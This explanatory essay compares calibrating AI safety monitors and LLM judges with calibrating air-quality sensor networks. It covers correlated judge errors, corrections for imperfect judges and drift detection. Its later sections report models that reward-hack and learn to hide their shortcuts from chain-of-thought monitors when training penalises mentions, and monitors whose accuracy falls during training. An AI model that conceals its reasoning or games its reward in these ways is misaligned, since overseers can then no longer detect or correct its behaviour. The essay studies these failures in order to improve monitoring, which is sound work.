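Li's product alarm runs a separate e-process for each quality and topic, such as helpfulness in creative writing, so that averaging doesn't hide a fall in one topic. It starts to count evidence of a problem only when the fall exceeds 0.05. If helpfulness fell by 0.3 in one of six equally common topics, the average over all topics would fall by only 0.05, and a pooled alarm would treat the product as healthy however long it ran.

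Even without a tolerance, evidence accumulates about a sixth as fast in a pooled test as in a test of the single topic. The pooled average draws on six times as many reviews, but the fall is only a sixth as large, and evidence grows roughly with the square of the change.

Li compared the two designs on a mild drop in quality within one topic. The pooled version never detected it, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. The version with separate topics detected it in 2% of runs at 10%, half at 20% and nearly three-quarters at 30%. Separate tests need enough reviews in each topic and a higher alarm threshold. With five qualities and six topics, each of the 30 e-processes has to reach 300, compared with 50 for five pooled ones.

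The product alarm still missed some drops in quality. When Li moved the drop to other topics and qualities, detection on HelpSteer2 ranged from 0% to 100%, and the method never caught a drop in the quality of mathematics answers.

Li did not divide the anchors by topic. Splitting 200 anchors across six topics would leave about 33 for each and raise the alarm level from 100 to 600. With pooled anchors, however, if a judge became harsher only on computer code, for example, the change could go unnoticed for much longer. A developer especially worried about one kind of harm could give it its own anchor set.

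## How far can the expensive reviewer be trusted as a standard?

Li's anchor set can show that a judge has changed, but not whether the judge or the people who rated the anchors were right to begin with. References in both AI monitoring and air sensing make errors, and calibration passes those errors on to the cheap instrument.

### Regulatory monitors that read too high

In 2016, EPA approved the Teledyne T640 particle monitor as equivalent to the filter method. It works by light scattering, as a PurpleAir sensor does. By 2023, about 400 of these monitors were supplying official data across the United States. EPA (2024) reported that they read about 20% higher than filter samplers at the same sites, and higher still where there was smoke from fires.

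With that bias, a town with a true annual average of 8 micrograms per cubic metre would appear to have 9.6, which is above the limit of 9 that EPA set in 2024. Anyone who calibrated a cheap sensor against a T640 would have built the same 20% bias into it. The two instruments would then have agreed in later comparisons at that station.

The manufacturer developed a correction using data from sites that had both a T640 and a filter sampler. EPA approved it in 2023 and applied it to the hourly data back to 2017, while keeping the original values. State agencies had reported the bias from early on. EPA's audits, which take portable filter samplers to a selection of sites each year, had also found it, but measured a smaller bias. The network kept growing despite these findings. The NR3 Coalition (2026), which has formally challenged EPA's data, argues that the corrected monitors may still read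 too high.

Although EPA calls both kinds of instrument the gold standard, Georgia's environmental regulator, Georgia EPD (2026), uses the term for the filter method.

### Reviewers who disagree

Reviewers of AI have no physical measurement to check their judgments against, like the weighed filter used to check air monitors. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, and reviewers of AI agents can agree less often. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether a customer service agent had followed a written policy. Both had the policy, the full transcript and the agent's actions. They agreed on 65% of cases in the first round. Agreement later rose to 74%, but chance alone would have produced about 63%, judging by the paper's chance-corrected score of 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

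Agreement was better in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where three people labelled the thoughts and actions of AI agents. All three agreed on 165 of 243 items, only two agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11. The agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.74. But the team had already dropped four items because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible, and a developer can't drop such items from live traffic.

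People find it especially hard to agree on how serious a harm is. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees et al., 2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. Five people rated each comment as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The raters had written criteria with examples, so the researchers attribute the disagreement to the subject rather than to vague instructions.

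### What a majority label hides

Developers usually reduce several reviewers' judgements of an exchange to the majority verdict. An exchange that 60 of 100 reviewers call harmful then gets the same label as one that all 100 call harmful. On the first exchange, a monitor that predicts a 95% chance of harm scores better than one that predicts 60%, even though 60% matches the share of reviewers who called it harmful. Calibrating on many such exchanges makes the monitor overconfident about the cases that people find hardest.

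In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured this effect on images with about 51 human labels each and on sentence pairs with 100 each, where people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Dogah fitted each model's temperature twice, first to a single label per item and then to the full spread of human labels. The second temperature was 1.26 to 3.48 times the first across all nine combinations of model and dataset, so calibration on single labels had left every model too confident.

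Dogah scored the probabilities by their squared distance from the share of people who chose each answer, summed over the possible answers. Using single labels instead of the full spread of answers raised this error by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentences. For one language model, the error was 0.318 with single labels and 0.265 with the full spread. Isotonic regression left the same kind of gap. The models are small by current standards, and on one set of sentences they got only about half the answers right, so the size of the effect may differ for a modern monitor.

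The repair can be cheap. On datasets of cyberbullying, abuse and irony, Bisharat and colleagues achieved most of the improvement available from retraining by adjusting existing models' probabilities to match the spread of labels. This method requires several labels per item, however. A developer who can pay for 1,000 reviews could have one person read each of 1,000 items or five people read each of 200. The first plan usually gives a better estimate of how common harm is, while the second shows which kinds of items people disagree about.

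Even when predictions match the spread of judgements, someone still has to decide whose judgement should count. On the irony data, the adjusted predictions came closer to the judgements of both men and women, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same because the model gives only one set of probabilities per comment.

### The correction for an imperfect judge

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct the rate of harm it reports. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is one minus the false-positive rate. The judge's flags include the harmful items it catches and the harmless items it gets wrong:

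observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a frontier model judges 5% of exchanges harmful. The table shows how the corrected rate depends on the judge's errors.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 4.5% |
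| 90% | 98% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 98% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 94% | −1.2% |

With a specificity of 95%, false alarms alone would produce the observed 5%, so the data contain no evidence of harm. The negative rate in the last row is impossible, so at least one of the three inputs is wrong. Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here because most items are harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, in which a monitor flags 10,089 of a million interactions and 90 of the flags are correct. A reviewer with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would confirm about 86 of those 90, but would also confirm about 100 of the 9,999 false flags, so more than half of its confirmations would be wrong.

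Estimating recall is even harder. An audit of 120,000 unflagged items should contain about one real miss, but this reviewer would report about 1,200. A second reviewer could check those 1,200 at little extra cost and would remove nearly all the false ones, as long as the two reviewers don't make the same mistakes.

### Margins of error for a judge

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, usually from a few hundred items that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the margin of error. Apart from small-sample adjustments, their formula is

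variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n judged items, θ is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful items, and b is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless ones.

Suppose the judge has read 10,000 exchanges and flagged 5%, and that people's labels on 100 harmful and 200 harmless items give a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimate that 3.4% of the exchanges are harmful, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 1.2% to 5.6%. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. A developer who ignored the judge's errors would report 5%, give or take 0.4 points, and that interval doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

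Judging more exchanges would hardly narrow the interval, but increasing the number of labelled harmless items from 200 to 1,000 would narrow it to between 2.3% and 4.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten items of each kind, then using the first estimates of the judge's errors to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

This correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs reviews of a random sample of the traffic being measured. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the base rate, so the developer can measure them on a set with a much higher share of harmful items. In tests in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points when the mix of labels in the calibration set changed. The paper's own method had a bias of up to 14 points, although it made better use of the labels when the mix stayed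 the same. The harmful items in the set must still resemble those in the traffic. Lee and colleagues also assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule, and treat the result as the truth.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items equally often. Dividing by a J of 0.88 multiplies an error by about 1.1, while dividing by 0.1 multiplies it by 10.

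*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from two other AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the shared rates didn't fit both.

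Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference with human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. A developer who compares the rate of harm before and after a model update runs the same risk if the reviewer is worse at recognising harm in the new model's answers. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

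Even a correction that works may leave an inconclusive result. In one comparison of two test conditions in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which includes zero.

### Passing a calibration along a chain

Many small monitors are never compared directly with a human reviewer. People check a frontier model on a few hundred items, the frontier model labels many thousands more, and the developer trains the monitor on those labels. The counterpart in sensor networks is *multi-hop calibration*. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) defines it as calibrating a sensor against already calibrated sensors, which need not be reference instruments.

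If the first step has a typical error of 3 units and the second a typical error of 4, and the errors are independent, the typical combined error is √(3² + 4²), or 5. It is less than 7 because the two errors sometimes partly cancel. If the errors are instead constant biases in the same direction, they add up to 7.

Ordinary regression adds an error at each step, called *regression dilution*, because noise in a sensor's readings makes the fitted slope too shallow. If noise accounts for 10% of the variance in each sensor's readings, the slope is 10% too low at every step. A pollution peak 100 units above average becomes 90 after the first sensor, 81 after the second and 31 after the eleventh. *SCAN* (Maag, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents a form of regression that avoids this for boxes containing several gas sensors. On a real chain of 11 steps, its error was up to 38% lower than that of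 standard methods.

Short chains can still be useful. In *Impact of multi-hop rendezvous calibration parameters on the accuracy of a network*, Pellegrino, Bulot and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on real readings from 16 sensors. They found that a moderate number of successive corrections reduced error, but that many could spread a local bias through the network.

### Motorbike taxis in Kampala

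A multi-hop chain uses only the comparisons along a single path from the reference to each sensor. Smith, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors*, developed a method that uses all the comparisons together. They built it for Kampala, Uganda, where motorbike taxis carry low-cost particle sensors past fixed ones. In late 2020, the network had two reference instruments, 45 fixed low-cost sensors and four on taxis.

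In their model, each low-cost sensor has an unknown correction factor that changes smoothly over time. When two sensors meet, their corrected readings should match except for noise. Reference readings are not corrected. The method finds the range of correction factors that best fits all the meetings, so a sensor's estimate can draw on several paths and on meetings weeks apart. An exact calculation would be too hard, so the researchers use *variational inference*, which adjusts a simpler probability distribution until it is as close as possible to the exact answer. The result includes a margin of error for each correction.

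To test the method, Smith and colleagues treated one of the two reference instruments as a sensor with an unknown calibration. They multiplied its readings by a factor that rose from 1 to 1.83 over 69 days, then tried to recover that factor from the network.

| Average error, µg/m³ | Uncorrected | Multi-hop | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference instrument with artificial drift | 12.71 | 8.67 | 5.5 |
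| New low-cost sensor, no artificial drift | 15.08 | 16.07 | 14.87 |

The variational method did much better than the multi-hop method on drift that the researchers had added artificially, even though they had tuned the multi-hop method on the test data. The variational method's 95% intervals also contained the true factor. Neither method made much difference on a real low-cost sensor that had barely drifted, so the evidence for the variational method comes from the artificial drift.

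They also applied it to people. Five volunteers and a neural network had identified the species of bumblebees in videos, and a trained researcher's labels served as the reference. Each labeller has a table, instead of a correction factor, giving the chance of each answer for each true species. This extends sensitivity and specificity to more than two categories. The method identified 84% of the 93 bees correctly, compared with 80% for a simple vote, a difference of about four bees.

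A developer could treat human reviewers, a frontier model and a small monitor as labellers in the same way. But the bee model assumes that, given the true species, labellers make mistakes independently. The sensor version has a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues give the example of a district where every low-cost sensor underestimates the smoke from a source such as burning tyres. These sensors would agree with one another, and only a reference instrument in the district could expose the error.

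### When agreement looks like accuracy

A monitor trained on a frontier model's labels can miss the same kinds of harmful exchanges that the frontier model misses. Suppose the frontier model recognises 80 of 100 harmful exchanges and misses 20 that use coded language, and the monitor catches 76 of the 80 but none of the 20. The monitor's recall is 95% (76 of 80) when measured against the frontier model's labels, but its true recall is 76% (76 of 100). More reviews by the frontier model would only narrow the margin of error around 95%, and if the frontier model audited the traffic the monitor didn't flag, it would miss the same 20 exchanges.

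How often a monitor matches its reference and how often the reference matches people aren't enough to calculate how often the monitor matches people. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), the reference labels for two safety datasets matched human labels on 92% and 93% of items. If a monitor matched such a reference 95% of the time, and the reference matched people 92% of the time, the monitor could agree with people on anywhere from 87% to 97% of items, depending on how often the two kinds of disagreement fall on the same items.

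There is good evidence that AI judges share errors even when nobody has deliberately trained one on another's verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the cheap classifier Jev with three larger language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. On the errors where Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

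Some of these errors may be faults in the human labels or reflect unwritten rating habits. For example, the AI judges gave lower marks than people did on most of the rating scales. The probe in Anthropic's cascade also made mistakes that differed more from a text classifier's, so a cheap monitor and its reviewer don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

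effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If they had been independent, that would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were less alike and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Choosing different kinds of model reduced the overlap somewhat but did not remove it.

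### Checking the monitor directly against people

To find a shared blind spot, the developer has to have people judge some items and compare their verdicts directly with the monitor's. If people agree with the frontier model but not the monitor, the monitor has made an error that more of the frontier model's labels might fix. If they agree with the monitor instead, the frontier model is wrong. The most informative items are those where the monitor and the frontier model agree but people disagree with both, and the developer can't find these by comparing the monitor with the frontier model. EPA's travelling filter samplers serve the same purpose, because they check a station against the filter method itself.

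The reviewers should not see the machines' verdicts, which might influence them. Both *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* and *AURA-Eval* withheld these verdicts from their annotators. Items that the machines flag won't expose a blind spot they share, and a random sample will contain few rare harms. It therefore helps to add user complaints, past incidents and attacks written by people, which neither machine selected.

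Independent labels can also show where a small monitor is better than the model that trained it. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on about 97,000 prompts labelled by Llama Guard 3, a larger safety model, and tested them on 6,361 prompts with labels from other sources. One small classifier flagged 3.8% of the harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8%, though the larger model did better on another part of the test. If Llama Guard 3 had supplied the test labels, it would have scored 100%, and the small classifier would have been marked wrong wherever it corrected one of the larger model's errors.

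Human checking changes more labels on some material than on others. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked people to relabel images of digits that a computer had generated and labelled. The majority verdict differed from the machine's label for about 33% of these images, and for about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits. On the images that people disagreed about, a small network trained on the machine's labels matched 88% of those labels, while the same network trained on people's majority verdicts matched only 57%. A developer with only the machine's labels would have chosen the network trained on them. This is an extreme case, since the images were deliberate blends of two digits.

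In *ATBench* (2026), by contrast, five researchers read all 1,000 records of AI agents at work and changed only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts, four of them from unsafe to safe. Automatic filters had already removed many obvious errors, and the reviewers belonged to the team that built the set. They were also correcting existing labels rather than assigning their own, which may have made them more likely to accept what they saw.

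## Where does the comparison with air sensors fail?

A particle sensor has no effect on the air it measures. Its errors come from things like dust, damp and age, and an engineer who has learned their pattern can correct for them. But if a developer uses a monitor's score to train an AI model, the model can change in ways that make the monitor less accurate. This is probably the most serious way the AI problem is harder. It is easier in other ways, mainly because a developer can store text and copy software exactly.

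### Training changes what the monitor reads

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models sometimes learn *reward hacking*, earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can often detect a shortcut because the reasoning mentions it. A developer might lower the score whenever the monitor detects a shortcut this way. The model can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

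Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

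A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have had a recall of 88.8% at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. A developer who counted only these mentions would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding tasks, penalizing shortcuts that a monitor detected. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors with random errors, even with a 30% error rate, did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. With random errors on 10% of items, a shortcut earned an expected 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the errors had no pattern that could make shortcuts earn more. Real monitors make systematic errors,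 which training can exploit.

Keeping a second monitor out of training, much as Barkjohn and colleagues kept one state out of their fit, gives only partial protection. In three of the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, accuracy fell by 43% for the language model used as the monitor and by 30% to 34% for three other language models not used in training.

Users who want harmful help may also change their wording to get past a monitor, so the monitor's recall can fall even if the developer never trains against it.

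### Can developers avoid or repair the damage?

The best reply is that developers can keep monitors' scores out of training, and that small lapses may do little harm. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring.

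Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but points out that OpenAI's tests could have missed a small effect. Graders disagreed about as often when only one was shown the reasoning as when their instructions differed slightly. If slightly different instructions alone cause disagreement on 3% of cases, this comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes the grade on 1%.

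A small effect could still matter. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. If the reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the score each time, this would affect only about 15 attempts in a million. In a very large training run, that might still be enough to teach the model to leave out such mentions. OpenAI's general measure of monitorability might not change. Redwood Research roughly estimates a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of this or other worrying things.

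Written reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody trains against a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several possible causes, including training that rewards short reasoning and larger models that rely less on written reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested the first cause by training a model to reason more briefly. On a set of science questions, a language model rated the completeness and readability of the reasoning at 3.79 out of 4 before this training and 3.48 after it.

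Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse such losses with further training. For each question, the model produces several attempts, each with its own reasoning and answer. The reward for the reasoning in one attempt is

reward = [log P(answer given its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer) over the reasoning from all attempts)] / length of answer

where P is the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose there are four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 40% given its own reasoning and 10% given the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 17.5%, so the part in square brackets is log(0.40 / 0.175), or 0.83. If the answer were equally likely whichever reasoning came before it, the reward would be zero. The training therefore favours reasoning from which a reader can predict the answer. It also limits how far the model can change the answers that follow a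 given piece of reasoning, which makes it costly to develop a private code.

On a model that earlier training had taught to hide its shortcuts, this raised the monitor's recall from 1.4% to 37.4% and its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changing answers, recall reached 54.5%, but the false-positive rate was 20.1%. Training the model just to write longer reasoning gave a recall of only 3.9%. The monitor still missed most shortcuts after the repair, but air agencies can't make a similar repair at all, because they can't make smoke easier to measure.

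The air-network practice that carries over best to AI monitors is checking an instrument against one that works on a different principle. Agencies check light-scattering sensors against filters, and Google similarly found the unmentioned shortcuts by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. A correction fitted before training isn't reliable, because the errors it was fitted to may change during training.

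### Harm has no unit

Calibrating AI monitors is harder than calibrating air sensors because AI review has no fixed physical standard. A reading of 12 micrograms per cubic metre means the same thing in Kampala as in Denver. Laboratories weigh filters on balances that they check against standard masses, and a chain of comparisons links those masses to national standards. Each comparison adds an uncertainty that the laboratory can state. For an AI reviewer, a written policy defines "harmful", and the company can rewrite that policy.

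The definition of PM2.5 is also partly a convention, since people chose the 2.5-micrometre cutoff and regulators specify how to collect the particles. Governments change the legal limits too, but old measurements remain valid when they do. If a town's air averaged 10 micrograms per cubic metre before EPA lowered the annual limit to 9 in 2024, that average was still correct afterwards, though it now exceeded the limit.

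A change in an AI policy can make existing labels out of date. Suppose a monitor flags 180 of the 200 harmful items in a test set, a recall of 90%. The company then widens its policy so that another 60 items count as harmful, and the monitor flags 15 of those. Recall is now 195 out of 260, or 75%, although neither the monitor nor the traffic has changed. If the company doesn't relabel its anchor set, a reviewer who correctly follows the new policy will also appear to have drifted.

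Air agencies store concentrations and work out afterwards which ones exceed a limit, and AI developers can copy part of this practice. A reviewer could record separately whether an exchange contains working attack code, whether the user gave evidence of authorisation, and whether the policy forbids the exchange. If the developer later changes its rule on authorised security testing, it can work out many of the new verdicts from these records without paying for new reviews, but not those that depend on something nobody recorded. The developer should also store the policy version with each label, so that nobody fits a correction to labels from two different policies.

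### Serious misuse is rare

The air beside a station contains some particles in nearly every hour, so an engineer can learn how a sensor responds to pollution by waiting. But when only one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, a developer who reviews a random sample of traffic learns almost nothing about the monitor's recall.

A single harmful conversation is much easier to miss than heavy smoke. Both are rare, but heavy smoke usually covers a whole area, so agencies know when to look for it.

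Rarity also makes it harder to notice that a monitor has stopped working. Outdoor air nearly always contains some particles, so a sensor that shows zero for a week is probably broken. A monitor for a very rare harm might raise no flags for a week because it is broken or because there was no harm to find.

The AI developer's one advantage is that it can plant harmful test cases at any time, whereas an air agency has to wait for a wildfire. But planted cases cover only known kinds of attack.

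Miskell and colleagues compared the spread of readings in Los Angeles with that of a similar site. This kind of comparison is still useful for harmless traffic, which is so plentiful that a shift in its scores shows up quickly and can warn of a change in the false-positive rate. It can't measure recall, because almost none of the scores come from harmful items. Barkjohn and colleagues kept all the most polluted days, and a developer should likewise keep every confirmed harm for testing or training.

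### Identical copies share every fault

If 100 air sensors each have a typical error of 5 micrograms per cubic metre, and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 5 / √100, or 0.5. But 100 copies of one AI monitor make identical errors when they read the same text, so averaging their outputs doesn't reduce the error. A fault in the monitor also affects the whole service at once, while a dirty inlet on one sensor affects readings in only one neighbourhood.

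Like copies of an AI monitor, air sensors share some faults, such as those caused by humidity or a bad batch. Identical copies of a monitor are easier to calibrate and repair than sensors because one correction works for all of them, though different groups of users may still need different thresholds.

Copies of an AI monitor always agree on the same text, so applying one correction across a network works better for them than for air sensors. But comparing neighbouring instruments, as sensor networks do, can't reveal errors in the copies, and even a different kind of monitor may share some of their blind spots.

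### Developers can score the same text again

An AI developer can run the same stored text through a monitor before and after a change, whereas an engineer cannot go back and measure past air with a new sensor. This makes the AI problem easier and small changes easier to detect.

Suppose the old version of a monitor flags 50 of 5,000 harmless prompts and the new version flags 80. If the developer tested the versions on two different samples, the standard error of the difference would be about √(50 + 80), or 11 flags. The increase of 30 would be 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. If both versions scored the same prompts and flagged 45 in common, they would disagree on only 40 prompts, with 5 flagged only by the old version and 35 only by the new one. The standard error would be about √40, or 6.3 flags, and the same increase would be 4.7 standard errors.

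The nearest equivalent in air monitoring is *calibration gas*, a gas mixture of known composition that technicians feed into an analyser. A "zero gas" contains none of the substance the analyser measures, so it can reveal a wrong offset. A "span gas" contains a known concentration, so it can reveal a loss of sensitivity. Stored harmless prompts work like zero gas, and known harmful prompts work like span gas. Workplace gas detectors also get a "bump test", a brief exposure to gas to check that the alarm sounds. A developer can run a similar test by sending a known harmful prompt through the live system. Either test shows whether the alarm works, but not how accurate the monitor is.

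Calibration gas works for gas analysers but not for light-scattering particle sensors. Some mixtures change in the cylinder as the gas reacts or sticks to the walls, so their certificates have expiry dates. Stored text doesn't decay, though its labels can become outdated when the policy changes. However, a cylinder's certificate gives the concentration and its uncertainty, often with a documented link to a national standard, and AI developers have no equivalent for harmfulness.

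Public test sets let different companies run the same tests and compare results. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's datasets for measuring how useful a model's written reasoning is to a monitor, along with code for calculating the score. But public test items may end up in the training data of later models, so a developer also needs private test items.

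The main limit of rescoring is that it tests the monitor on old behaviour. In Google's training run, a monitor would have scored the early transcripts the same at the end of the run as at the start, even though the model had begun to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. To detect this kind of change, the developer has to give the updated model the old tasks and review its new answers. Exact repeats are also harder to get when the reviewer is a language model, because it may give different verdicts on the same text.

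### Updates have dates, but causes can go unnoticed

Calibration is also easier for AI monitors in that a company usually knows when its own AI model will change and can recalibrate the monitor before release, whereas an air sensor drifts while it is in use.

But a company can know the release date without knowing everything that changed. OpenAI found the accidental grading of reasoning only after it built an automated system to search past training runs. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

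A test before release can still detect the effects of an unknown change if they are large enough and the test covers them. Regular checks like those for air sensors remain useful as a backstop between updates.

Air agencies also correct their past records, as EPA did for the T640 monitors, but a correction formula can only estimate what a better instrument would have shown. The practice works better for AI because a developer who has kept the text can run the repaired monitor on it and find harmful exchanges that the faulty version missed.
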